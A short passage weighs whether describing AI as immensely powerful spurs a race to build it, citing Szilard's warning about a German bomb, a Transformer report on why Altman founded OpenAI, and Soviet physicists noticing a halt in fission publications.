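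Describing AI as immensely powerful may make people want to build it first. Szilard's warning about a German bomb helped start the American one, and Transformer reports that writings on AI catastrophe, which alarmed others, inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Companies would surely have found the commercial value of language models without those writings, though perhaps later. Keeping quiet doesn't reliably prevent a race either, since Soviet physicists were alerted when their colleagues abroad stopped publishing on fission.
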